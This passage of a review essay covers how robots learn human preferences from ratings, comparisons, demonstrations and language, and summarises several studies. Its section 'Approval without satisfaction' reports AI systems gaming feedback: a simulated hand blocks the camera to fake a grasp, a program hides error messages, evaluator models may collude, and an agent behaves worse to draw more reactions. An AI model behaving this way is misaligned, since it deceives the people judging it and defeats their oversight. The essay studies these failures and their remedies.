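For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 labels covering 41 differently named qualities. On four tasks with real robots, the method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points, though part of this advantage may come from having about five labels per pair. A further comparison, in simulation, was with a method that received an equal number of overall comparisons. The two were close at rearranging objects (84% success against 79%). The gap was large for placing a nut quickly on a particular peg, because the robot had seen only slow examples for that peg and fast examples for another. The separate qualities let it combine them.

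Each label took about half as long as an overall comparison because people watched the videos once and answered several questions, but a pair with five labels would still take roughly two and a half times as long as an overall comparison. The method also doesn't learn how much each quality matters to a particular person. Someone has to set a target for each quality when the robot is in use, so a robot that has learned both hygiene and speed still hasn't learned how Ana would weigh one against the other.

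Language can also add a feature that the robot doesn't yet consider, such as noise, which button presses cannot do. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, presents a system called FLEX that edits the list of features when someone complains, for example by telling the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop.

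1. FLEX asks a language model whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, the model names a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
2. The language model looks for the broader intention and generalises the feature, here from laptops to all electronics.
3. It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The researchers tested FLEX in simple grid worlds, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible). They compared it with methods that could only add or only remove features, and with a language model that rewrote the whole list at once.

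| What was wrong with the features | Add only | Remove only | Rewrite at once | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One was missing | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| One was too specific | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| One was irrelevant | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

In simulated arm tasks with five corrections in a row, FLEX learned what the person wanted after one or two and kept performing well as the objects changed. Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for task performance, for understanding their intentions and for avoiding unintended consequences. Against the remove-only method, only the difference in understanding was significant. As in the DemPref study, the researchers told people which preference to teach.

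FLEX uses language to decide which features matter, but ignores what people say about how much each one matters. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", the remark changes nothing because the robot already has that feature. Good and bad presses could perhaps help set the weights once the features are right, replacing some of the demonstrations. FLEX also generalises by guessing from common sense. Most people who want coffee kept away from a laptop also want it kept away from a phone, but the researchers acknowledge that such guesses fail for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones a robot is least likely to work out for itself.

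## Tests that set the kinds of feedback side by side

In theory, a demonstration teaches a robot several times as much as a "good" or "bad" rating. To test this, researchers have to give the same robot the same task and change only the kind of feedback. Few have done so, and most of them used simulated people.

In an early test in 2022, Fitzgerald and colleagues compared their system, INQUIRE, with robots that could ask for only one kind of feedback and with DemPref, which always starts with demonstrations and then switches to comparisons. INQUIRE can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a verdict, and it picks the question that should reveal the most about the person's weights.

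In one of the four simulated tasks, the robot estimated eight hidden weights directly, and in another it learned eight weights for steering a simple machine towards a goal. The other two tasks, landing a spacecraft and spacing toppings evenly on the left half of a pizza, had four weights each. Every robot asked 20 questions. After each answer, the researchers measured how far its estimated weights pointed away from the true ones and how well it would perform in ten test situations.

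In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023), the simulated teacher showed the best behaviour in a random sample when the robot asked for a demonstration. When the robot asked for a correction, the teacher looked for a large improvement that changed the robot's behaviour only a little. The teacher said "good" to any behaviour that scored at least as well as 75% of a random sample.

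On average across all the tasks, INQUIRE estimated the weights more accurately and performed better than DemPref or any robot that asked only one kind of question, including the one that asked only for good/bad verdicts. Its lead was clearest when all 20 questions had to start from the same situation.

### Why it asked for a demonstration first

In the three tasks that allowed demonstrations, INQUIRE began with one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though it sometimes returned to demonstrations in the spacecraft landing task. The three deliveries from the pizza kitchen help explain why it used this order.

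Suppose a cook who never makes mistakes can choose among three deliveries: cheese first with a crowded worktop, (1, 0.2); sauce first with a clear worktop, (0, 0.9); and sauce first with a crowded worktop, (0, 0.2). A demonstration picks one of the three, while a comparison or a good/bad verdict has only two possible answers. If the cook demonstrates the delivery with the clear worktop, the robot learns that w₂ is positive and that w₁ is less than 0.7w₂.

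A second demonstration in the same kitchen would repeat the same delivery and teach the robot nothing. But the robot can ask the cook to compare the two crowded deliveries. Their scores differ by w₁, so the answer shows whether the cook likes having the cheese first at all. If the robot takes "good" to mean "the best available", as INQUIRE does, a good/bad verdict on either delivery wouldn't help, because the robot already knows that neither is the best.

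Fitzgerald and colleagues left demonstrations out of the task with hidden weights because a demonstration would have given the robot the answer. INQUIRE used its first 14 to 18 questions to get corrections, then switched to comparisons. Like a demonstration, a correction picks one behaviour from many, so it is most useful while the robot knows little.

### When questions have a price

In a second version of the test, each demonstration cost 20, each correction 15, each comparison 10 and each verdict 5. INQUIRE then asked for more verdicts: at the start when steering the machine, in the middle when estimating the hidden weights, and on and off throughout when landing the spacecraft. On average, it also got closer to the true weights than the other robots did for the same total cost.

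INQUIRE divides the information gain of each question by the logarithm of its cost, which favors verdicts less than dividing by the cost itself would. A demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict, but the logarithm of its cost is only 1.86 times as large. INQUIRE therefore prefers a demonstration if it is more than 1.86 times as informative as a verdict. The table shows the effect for the cook who has four equally likely wishes and slips one time in ten.

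| What the cook does | Information gain (bits) | Assumed cost | Gain divided by cost | Gain divided by log of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "good" or "bad" to item A | 0.41 | 5 | 0.082 | 0.25 |
| Chooses between A and B | 0.27 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.12 |
| Takes the item they want | 1.37 | 20 | 0.069 | 0.46 |

A robot that divided by cost would ask for a verdict here, but INQUIRE would ask for a demonstration. Because INQUIRE uses the logarithm of cost, its choice also depends on the units in which cost is measured. If all the costs were ten times as large, the logarithm for a demonstration would be only 1.35 times that for a verdict, so the lower cost of a verdict would affect INQUIRE's choice even less.

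The values for the time and effort each kind of feedback takes were also assumed. Fitzgerald and colleagues offer them as an example of what a designer could enter, and nobody measured how long a person took to answer or how tiring it was. The simulated teacher also made no errors. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a slightly poor demonstration can still be useful, while a mistaken verdict gives the robot the opposite of what the person meant. Mistakes by real people could therefore make verdicts lose more of their value than demonstrations would.

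The test doesn't settle how much a large number of verdicts could achieve either. The researchers counted four verdicts as equal to one demonstration, so a robot could ask for 80 verdicts instead of 20 demonstrations. But choosing verdict questions took so much computation in the pizza task that they ended this comparison for the verdict-only robot after 20 verdicts.

### Twenty verdicts or twenty demonstrations

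Callaghan later ran a similar test on a harder pizza task with six features, such as how much of the pizza the toppings cover and how far apart they are. Each robot received 20 answers from a simulated teacher, and the score measured how similar its pizza was to the teacher's ideal, with 1 being perfect. The table gives averages over ten sessions for robots that represented preferences the same way their teacher did.

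| What the teacher wanted from each feature | Verdicts | Corrections | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Robot chose among all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much or as little as possible | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A low, middle or high value | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A specific value | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Good/bad feedback ranked last every time. Results varied so much between sessions that its gap with corrections could be due to chance, but its gap with comparisons is too large for that.

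Unlike in the earlier test, a free choice of questions was no better than demonstrations alone. This is probably because each demonstration here was a whole pizza, which is what the robot later had to reproduce. In the 2022 pizza task, a demonstration placed only a single topping.

The verdict-only robots also had a poor model of their teacher. In Callaghan's formula, the probability that a behaviour with score r gets a "good" is

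P("good") = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βr))

with β set to 20. For two of the three kinds of preference, the weights and the features are always positive, so the score is too. Even a score of 0.1 then gives a 98% chance of a "good". A robot that expects approval for almost everything learns almost nothing when it gets it.

The simulated teacher was much stricter. It approved only of behaviour in the upper half of the range from a minimum score to the best possible score, and it raised the minimum as the robot improved. A model with a threshold would probably have learned more from the same 20 verdicts. But it might not have changed how the kinds of feedback ranked, because verdicts did worst with the first kind of preference, where scores can be negative and the formula is less lopsided.

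Eleven people also taught a robot that could choose among all four kinds of question. In the pizza task, it mostly asked for demonstrations and comparisons. Nobody taught it with good/bad verdicts alone, so the study can't confirm the ranking from simulation.

### Stars or choices

In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback from real people. At Bielefeld University, 30 people taught Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Half rated each movement from one to five stars, and the other half picked the better of two movements. Everyone started from the same demonstration by an experimenter, in which the ball narrowly missed the cup. A session ended after five hits in a row or 80 movements.

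The two groups needed different learning algorithms. With stars, Pepper tried ten variations of its current movement, then adjusted the movement towards the best-rated ones. With choices, it tried two variations in opposite directions and adopted the preferred one straight away.

| | Stars | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Movements up to the first hit | 36 | 19 |
| Answers up to the first hit | 36 | About 10 |
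| Share of all movements that hit | 18% | 30% |
| People whose robot managed five hits in a row | 7 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Average length of the session | 389 seconds | 432 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Choices did clearly better on the first three measures. Learning was nearly four times as fast per answer, but about twice as fast per movement watched, because each answer required watching two movements. With so few people, the difference in five-hit runs could be due to chance, and the differences in time and workload were not statistically significant. Choices therefore gave better results for about the same time and effort, but people did not rate the robot as more successful or the system as easier to use.

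To test whether the choice algorithm was simply better than the star algorithm, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with two cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup, and ran each algorithm 30 times. With exact measurements, the star algorithm had the higher share of hits (25% against 19%), and the two did not differ significantly in how soon the first hit came. The researchers attribute the choice algorithm's better results with people to the human teachers.

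In the interviews, six of the 15 people who gave stars said they had changed how they judged during the session, compared with none of the 14 who answered this question in the group that compared movements. Several had first given five stars when the ball came close to the cup, but later gave five only for a hit. The same near miss could therefore get five stars early on and three later, whereas someone comparing two movements can always judge one against the other.

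The camera test shows that the choice algorithm has no advantage when the feedback is perfect, but it doesn't show that both algorithms cope equally well with human inconsistency. The people giving stars also didn't know that Pepper waited for ten ratings before changing anything. One of them rated strictly to make the robot change its movement and was puzzled when nothing happened.

Good and bad buttons would probably have done worse than stars in this setup. If all ten early movements miss the cup and the teacher presses "bad" for each, the feedback doesn't indicate which way Pepper should move, while stars can still separate a near miss from a wild one. Everyone agrees that the ball should land in the cup, so the study shows that people are better at comparing than at rating when they judge skill. The same may not hold when they judge what they like.

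### What people find easy to give

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), from researchers at Oregon State University, measured how much work people found each kind of feedback to be. Thirty people taught a robot arm to deliver a soft toy and a hard box without hitting other objects on the table, some of them fragile. They practised four kinds of feedback by answering four questions of each kind, then rated the workload from 1 to 7.

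Participants rated the workload of saying whether a move was safe at 2.11, and of guiding the arm by hand to a safe position at 2.62. This was the only statistically significant difference between any two kinds of feedback, and it is small. INQUIRE treated a demonstration as four times as burdensome as a verdict, while these participants found both fairly easy. Workload ratings don't measure time, though, and 16 practice answers are too few to tire anyone's arm.

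Each person then taught the robot in four ways. The full method chose both where on the table to ask and which kind of feedback to request. It favoured kinds that had been informative so far, were likely to get an answer and took little effort, with a bonus for kinds it had rarely used. Afterwards the robot made its deliveries, with a penalty of 5 for each mild collision and 10 for each severe one.

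| How the robot asked | Average penalty | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the places and the kind of feedback | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Chose the kind of feedback, random places | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Chose the places, always asked for a demonstration | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| Older method based on how reliably people give each kind | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The full method did much better than demonstrations alone. Its lead over the older method was about the size of the standard error, so it could easily be chance. Choosing where to ask mattered about as much as choosing how to ask, perhaps because many of the random questions were about parts of the table with nothing to hit. The full method did not significantly reduce workload compared with demonstrations alone.

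Demonstrations did badly in this test and very well in Callaghan's, and much of the difference comes from how each robot used them. The arm only checked whether the person's move matched the one it had planned, then marked its own move as acceptable if they matched and unacceptable if they didn't. This reduces a demonstration to a good/bad verdict that takes more effort to give. The verdict can also be wrong, since the person may have picked one of several safe moves.

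Corrections and comparisons could both lead the arm to label safe moves as unacceptable. Suppose it can move in four directions and only one would hit a glass bowl. If the arm plans that move and the person presses "no", it gets one correct label. If the person instead corrects the arm by moving it left, it marks the other three directions as unacceptable, although two of them are safe. If the arm asks the person to choose between two safe moves, it marks the one not chosen as unacceptable. Pressing "no" also has a flaw, because the arm treats every rejected move as a severe collision.

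No one in the study taught the arm with good/bad feedback alone, so the study doesn't show how well that would have worked. In earlier simulated tests, the full method did at least as well as a robot that always asked for the least demanding kind of feedback, but those tests again relied on assumptions about how demanding each kind was.

### Ten thousand answers of each kind

The broadest comparison, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, is entirely simulated. It tested six kinds of feedback on ten tasks: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with cars. In each task, the learner received 10,000 answers of one kind. The ratings ran from 1 to 10 and could carry up to 3.3 bits each, so the study offers little evidence about plain "good" or "bad" feedback.

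Descriptions, in which the simulated person says how good a certain type of moment is, usually gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. Comparisons were not generally better than the other kinds of feedback. However, the test unfairly favored descriptions, because the researchers grouped similar moments and gave the learner each group's average true reward, which comes close to revealing the hidden reward function. A rating, by contrast, covered up to 50 steps at once, and the learner had to work out which steps accounted for it. The researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from real people.

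When the researchers also added errors to the answers, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions. In this test, errors in comparisons mostly affected nearly equal pairs. The researchers note that this may underestimate human error, since a person can also press the wrong button on an easy pair.

A learned reward that closely matched the true one did not reliably lead to good behaviour, and some poor matches worked well. The reward learned from demonstrations for the humanoid robot matched the true one badly, but the robot moved almost as well as the expert. A cook would notice only how the robot behaves. In all of these tests, ranking the kinds of feedback by that behaviour can give a different order from ranking them by weight error.

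Combining the kinds of feedback had mixed results. The average of all six learned rewards did as well as the best single kind for one running robot, but no better than a typical single kind for a two-legged walker.

All these comparisons are per answer, and 10,000 answers are too many to expect from someone at home. People needed 27 seconds for one preference query in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, so 10,000 would take 75 hours.

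### Answers, minutes and effort

The ranking depends on what one counts, and most of the tests counted only answers.

| Test | Who answered | Per answer | Per minute | Per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald and colleagues | Simulated teacher | Demonstrations first, then comparisons | Not measured | More verdicts, at assumed costs |
| Callaghan | Simulated teacher | Demonstrations best, verdicts worst | Not measured | Not measured |
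| *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* | Simulated teacher | Descriptions usually best | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hindemith and colleagues | 30 people | Choices beat stars | Choices did better in similar time | Choices did better for similar workload |
| *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* | 30 people | A mix beat demonstrations alone | Not measured | Verdicts took less work than demonstrations, but nobody tested how much they taught |

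The evidence that a robot learns more from 20 demonstrations than from 20 good/bad ratings comes only from simulated teachers that made no mistakes. The best evidence from real people is about star ratings rather than good/bad ratings, and it favours comparisons over stars.

Even a careful count of minutes in these studies would undervalue verdicts, because people watched the robot only to teach it. A cook using the robot needs a delivery anyway. Suppose a delivery takes 20 seconds and a press takes one. A verdict then takes one extra second of the cook's time, while a comparison adds 21, because the arm has to make a second delivery just for the question. If both answers carried the same amount of information, the verdict would provide 21 times as much per extra second. None of these tests measured this advantage.

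## When the robot misreads the reaction

A one-second button press is useful only if the robot interprets it correctly. If the robot starts from a wrong assumption about the person, more presses can make it more certain of the wrong preference.

### A preference the robot has no feature for

Suppose a robot arm carries coffee to Ana's desk, and it has only one feature for its route, which is 1 if the route is straight and 0 if it makes a detour. The straight route passes over her laptop. Ana likes quick deliveries (a weight of 1) but hates having coffee above her laptop (a weight of −3), so she scores the straight route 1 − 3 = −2 and presses "bad".

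The arm's model has no feature for the laptop, so it can only represent her as liking straight routes (a weight of 1) or disliking them (−1). Under the "probably good" formula, the probability of a "bad" is 27% if she likes them and 73% if she dislikes them. Starting from even odds, the arm's estimated probability that she dislikes straight routes rises to 73% after one "bad", 95% after three and over 99% after five.

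The arm's uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to 0.06, and it now makes the detour, which Ana approves of. The mistake only matters once she puts the laptop away, because the arm keeps making the detour when there is nothing to avoid. Her reactions to the detour can't correct the mistake. A detour scores 0 under both weights, so the arm expects a "good" half the time under either one and stays over 99% sure.

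Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how a missing feature affects a robot's learning. They had 500 simulated people teach a robot arm. These people differed in how much they cared about three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. DemPref, the method that refines demonstrations with comparisons, did well when it had all three features. When it lacked one, its behaviour got worse with more answers because it interpreted every answer using only the two features it had.

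The same problem occurred with demonstrations and corrections. In a second simulation, people gave one demonstration and 19 corrections to a robot arm that could account only for its distance to the goal. One of the standard methods treated every push as information about the goal, even when the person was pushing the arm away from a laptop.

To address this, Mehta and Losey train a neural network to score the robot's states directly instead of using preset features. The network beat DemPref when one feature was missing, but DemPref did better when all the features were known. The network also beat both standard correction methods when the task was to avoid a laptop or keep a cup upright. However, it can't learn to avoid a laptop if the robot's sensors don't register where the laptop is.

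Networks usually need a lot of data, but this one learned from only six inputs per person in a study with 15 people. It made many slightly altered copies of what each person had shown and learned to score the original higher. This method would be risky with a "good" press, because someone who finds a delivery good enough hasn't said that it is better than every small variation.

### A feature the person forgot to teach

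Sometimes the robot has the right feature, but the person's teaching gives it almost no information about that feature. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at a different distance each time. A standard learner infers that the distance doesn't matter to the person, who may just have had too much to attend to.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this variation to detect neglected features. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares the result with simulated trajectories in which it knows whether the feature mattered. A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

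Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. In each condition, they gave three more demonstrations for each of two tasks, and the researchers measured how much these improved the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the robot did before asking for more demonstrations | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed how it currently behaved | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

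The changes are small, but the difference between naming the feature and the other two conditions is well beyond chance. Without guidance, extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse. The gain came from both the explanation and a learning rule that gave the named feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. The robot always named the right feature by design, so the study didn't test whether it could find that feature from real people's demonstrations.

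The same researchers later replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions*. In their study, naming the feature and starting from a better estimate of the weights helped more together than separately. In simulations where the person had neglected only one feature, naming it helped for the first few answers, but then the robot's behaviour started to get worse. The answers were all about that feature, so its weight kept growing, and the other weights shrank because the method limits their total size. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the question once the robot has learned enough about the neglected feature, but they haven't tested when to do so.

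Both methods need the feature to be on the robot's list. Adding a new feature requires either language, as in the FLEX system, or a method that learns without a list. A robot with only "good" and "bad" buttons can at most detect that a feature is missing. If Ana presses "bad" for the straight route on Monday and "good" on Tuesday, when the laptop is in her bag, no single weight on straightness explains both responses. The robot should then check for a missing feature before treating Ana's feedback as careless.

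### Features that always appear together

Even with a complete list of features, a robot can't tell from feedback which of two features matters if they always vary together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every scene it learns from, the large box is red and the small one is blue.

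Button presses can't separate size from colour if the large boxes are always red and the small ones always blue, just as they can't separate order from clutter in deliveries where the two always change together. Someone who gives size a weight of 2 and ignores colour scores the large red box 2 and the small blue one 0. Someone who gives red a weight of 2 and ignores size gives the same scores. These two people disagree only when the robot meets a large blue box beside a small red one.

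A robot that keeps a probability for every set of weights would remain uncertain about which explanation is right, and could offer a large blue box to find out. A neural network trained to fit the answers usually learns one explanation with no indication of uncertainty, and its predictions are all correct until the colours change.

Hwang and colleagues have the person add a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, works in three steps:

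1. A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which acts as a direction.
2. ReCouPLe splits its numerical summary of each trajectory, φ, into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder:

   φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

3. Training makes the first part account for the person's choice. In the stricter version of the method, it also pushes the remainder to score the same for both trajectories, so that nothing in the remainder can explain the choice.

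The network could still encode colour in the first part. To make this harder, ReCouPLe learns several tasks with the same reason at once. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so no single colour identified it in both.

The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each learner gave the higher score to the trajectory with the larger cube.

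| Learner | Picking | Placing | Picking, from camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, one task | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Comparisons only, two tasks | 60% | 82% | 17% |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 62% | 80% | 29% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82% | 94% | 71% |

With the original colours, all four had been right at least 94% of the time in the first two columns. The 17% is far worse than tossing a coin, which means the network had learned to look for red.

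Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the learners without ReCouPLe, while ReCouPLe reached 91% on picking. People may not need to explain every answer, since ReCouPLe still reached 78% when only a quarter of the answers came with a reason. But a program wrote all the reasons, and they were always true, whereas real people give vague and sometimes wrong ones.

Comparisons clearly share this failure, and demonstrations would too, because if the large box is always red, a person who wants the large box would reach for the red one every time. The robot needs words to tell the two features apart. Following "bad" with "too close to the laptop" should help in the same way, though ReCouPLe has only learned from comparisons.

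### Trusting the person too much

If the robot's β is set too high, it overestimates how reliable people are, and a single mistake can mislead it badly. Suppose Ana compares the two deliveries from the pizza kitchen and mistakenly picks the crowded one that Ben would prefer. With β = 1, a robot that began with even odds becomes 66% sure that it is working for Ben. With β = 10, it becomes 98% sure, because it considers such a mistake by Ana almost impossible. Because it stops asking questions at 95% confidence, it would then ask her nothing more.

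Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested how much this matters in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Simulated people used demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops to teach a robot which colours of square to prefer on a grid. One version of the robot assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β by asking for feedback five times on each of four reward functions it already knew. It did about as well as a robot that knew the true value.

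Ghosal and colleagues prove part of why overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If the person never errs, the true weights fit the feedback as well as any others, whatever β the robot assumes. If the person does err, the probability of the mistake under the true weights shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the robot's estimate moves away from the true weights. They recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate of β.

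This result seems to conflict with the pizza simulation, in which too low a β nearly tripled the error in the weights, because the two studies mainly measured different things. Ghosal and colleagues also found that a low β made the learned rewards less accurate, but the robot's behaviour stayed about as good.

Fitting β can help even when people err in a consistent direction. In one test, the demonstrators were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the best moments of a trajectory. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted one and 0.05 with an exact model of the bias, though the last two are too close to tell apart. Fitting β didn't help with demonstrators who were too optimistic about what would happen next, because the value that suited one reward function didn't suit another. Politeness might be a similar problem, since it makes a cook's "good" less reliable than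 her "bad".

A wrong β also affects which kind of feedback the robot asks for. Demonstrations were the most informative kind from reliable people, but comparisons were better from unreliable people, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. Someone who chooses almost at random from hundreds of trajectories will usually demonstrate one that provides little information about what they want, whereas a comparison can limit them to two informative options.

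Seven real people then taught the robot on the same kind of grid, with controls that sometimes slipped during demonstrations. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback. Richer feedback therefore has the same problem, and can make it worse if it is hard to give. Nobody in the study used a good/bad button. Calibrating one would mean asking people to judge a few deliveries by someone else's taste, which would show how often they make mistakes but might not show how much politeness affects their ratings of their own dinner.

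### Approval without satisfaction

A robot that simply tries to collect "good" presses, rather than work out what the person wants, can fail in another way. It can find behaviour that gets the person to press "good" even though it isn't what they want.

In the best-known case, from OpenAI's 2017 *Learning from human preferences*, people watched single-camera clips of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The people were choosing between two clips, so using comparisons instead of good/bad ratings does not prevent this problem. A demonstration might have helped, since it would have shown the fingers closing around the object.

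The hand could learn to fool the viewer by trial and error, without any notion of deception. Suppose a real grasp works half the time, and the viewer presses "good" 90% of the time when the object seems to be held and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Honest attempts then get a "good" 50% of the time, while blocking the view gets one 90% of the time, so trial and error will find the second strategy. A robot that infers preferences can avoid this mistake if it also models what the viewer could see. When the view is blocked, a "good" is equally likely with or without a grasp, so it isn't evidence of one.

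*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a later theoretical paper, describes two opposite ways this can go wrong. In its example, a program installs software and a person judges it by reading a log. If the person is too trusting, the program does best by hiding its error messages. If the person is too suspicious and takes a short log as a sign of skipped work, the program does best by printing a long log, even though the person doesn't want to read it. In the kitchen, the equivalents would be an arm that drops olives behind the mixing bowl and an arm that holds up every container for inspection before putting it down.

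*AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that the problem becomes harder when the evaluator is another machine, because the two learned models may begin to collude. This could affect home robots if a language model gives feedback in the owner's place to reduce button presses.

One remedy is for the robot to ask for feedback before it acts. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) points out that if an action distorts the person's judgement, any feedback given afterwards is distorted too. If the arm proposes "move in front of the camera" and waits, the person can judge the proposal while the view is still clear. Waiting for permission at every step is impractical, so in the paper's main method the robot asks about one action while carrying out another. An action that distorts the feedback then gains no special advantage from doing so. Either way, the cook has to judge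 a proposed action instead of a completed delivery, which loses much of the ease of using a button.

A robot can also get stuck repeating the same actions to earn praise, like a dog that steps back and forth for biscuits. This is more likely when trainers are generous with praise. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) cites a study by Knox and Stone in which 17% of people kept praising a Tetris program that played very badly.

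TAMER avoids such loops by considering only the next press, but this works only if people judge each step by where it leads. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows that TAMER learns a bad policy when the feedback describes only the immediate result. If Ana presses "good" only when the pizza is finished, TAMER won't learn to prefer the early steps that lead there. An arm that adds up future presses can learn those steps, but it can also fall into the loop, so choosing between the two methods requires knowing how the trainer gives feedback.

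Another proposal is to ignore praise. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reviews the arguments for and against this. Without positive feedback, the robot can't learn to act just to collect praise, and systems that read only error signals from the brain have still learned. But people mostly give praise, so the robot would lose most of its data. A robot arm that only avoids complaints might also learn to do nothing, since that is safest.

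Rewarding a robot for reactions of any kind also creates a bad incentive. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which a program was designed to behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. It received more feedback but performed worse. A robot rewarded for keeping people engaged could learn this behaviour without being designed to do it.

### Preferences that change

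A preference the robot has inferred correctly can still go out of date. Suppose Ana's presses are right 90% of the time and she has approved of "cheese first" 20 times. Each "good" multiplied the odds that she prefers it by nine. If she then changes her mind, a robot that assumes fixed preferences needs 20 "bad" presses to return to even odds.

If the robot assumes a 1% chance before each press that Ana's preference has flipped, its confidence levels off at about 99.9%, so it can adapt quickly when she changes her mind. Two "bad" presses bring it back to roughly even odds, and a third makes it 90% sure of the new preference. The drawback is that two accidental presses in a row have the same effect as two that reflect a real change.

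With many weights, it is simpler to discount old feedback. Each time a new press arrives, the robot multiplies the influence of every past press by a number λ, slightly below 1. In the long run, it learns from the equivalent of 1 / (1 − λ) full-strength presses.

| λ | Equivalent number of presses | New presses until an old one counts half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 17 |
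| 0.98 | 50 | 34 |

Estimating the eight weights in the pizza study takes at least 27 button presses, so the discount factor λ can't be much below 0.96. A cook who gives about ten presses over three pizzas would then have to make about five more pizzas before an old opinion lost half its influence. Button feedback alone can't track tastes that change faster. Discounting by elapsed time also makes more sense than discounting by press, because someone who hasn't used the robot since last summer may well want something different now.

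How fast preferences change depends on the person and the task. *Human or Robot?* (2025), an analysis of parcel deliveries, found that people who had rarely used the delivery robot were more inclined to choose it for valuable packages, and that this tendency weakened with use. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), online and in-person studies found that robots that influenced people over a few interactions later failed to do so, because people adapted to them. A fixed model of how someone reacts therefore becomes inaccurate even if what they want stays the same.

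Boredom needs different treatment because it depends on what the robot has just done. Someone who presses "bad" when a robot plays the same song for the third time in a row may still love the song. Baraka and Veloso (2015), in *Adaptive interaction of persistent robots to user temporal preferences*, account for this with user models that cover boredom and a taste for change or surprise. Their robot asks for a rating after every encounter and learns the settings of the model that applies to that person. They demonstrated the method by personalising the light animations on CoBot, a mobile service robot.

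Moods, like boredom, are a case of a missing feature, which discounting only hides. If Ana wants speed on weekday evenings and a tidy worktop on Sundays, a robot that discounts quickly will lose what it learned on Sunday before the next one. It would do better with a feature for the day or for how rushed she is.

Some recent systems store preferences as separate items that they can revise one at a time. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), the agent keeps an explicit memory of what the user likes and updates entries, such as a favourite drink, when feedback shows they are out of date. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) represents each user's wishes as arguments for and against the robot's options. Adding or removing one argument can change which option wins while leaving the other arguments in place.

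Richer feedback also goes out of date, and a demonstration takes more work to replace than a button press. Comparisons keep the robot from mistaking higher standards for a change of taste. If Ana has come to expect more from the arm, she may press "bad" for a delivery she used to approve of, but when choosing between two deliveries, she would still pick the same one as before. People can report a real change fastest in words, since "I've gone off cheese" can replace 20 old presses.
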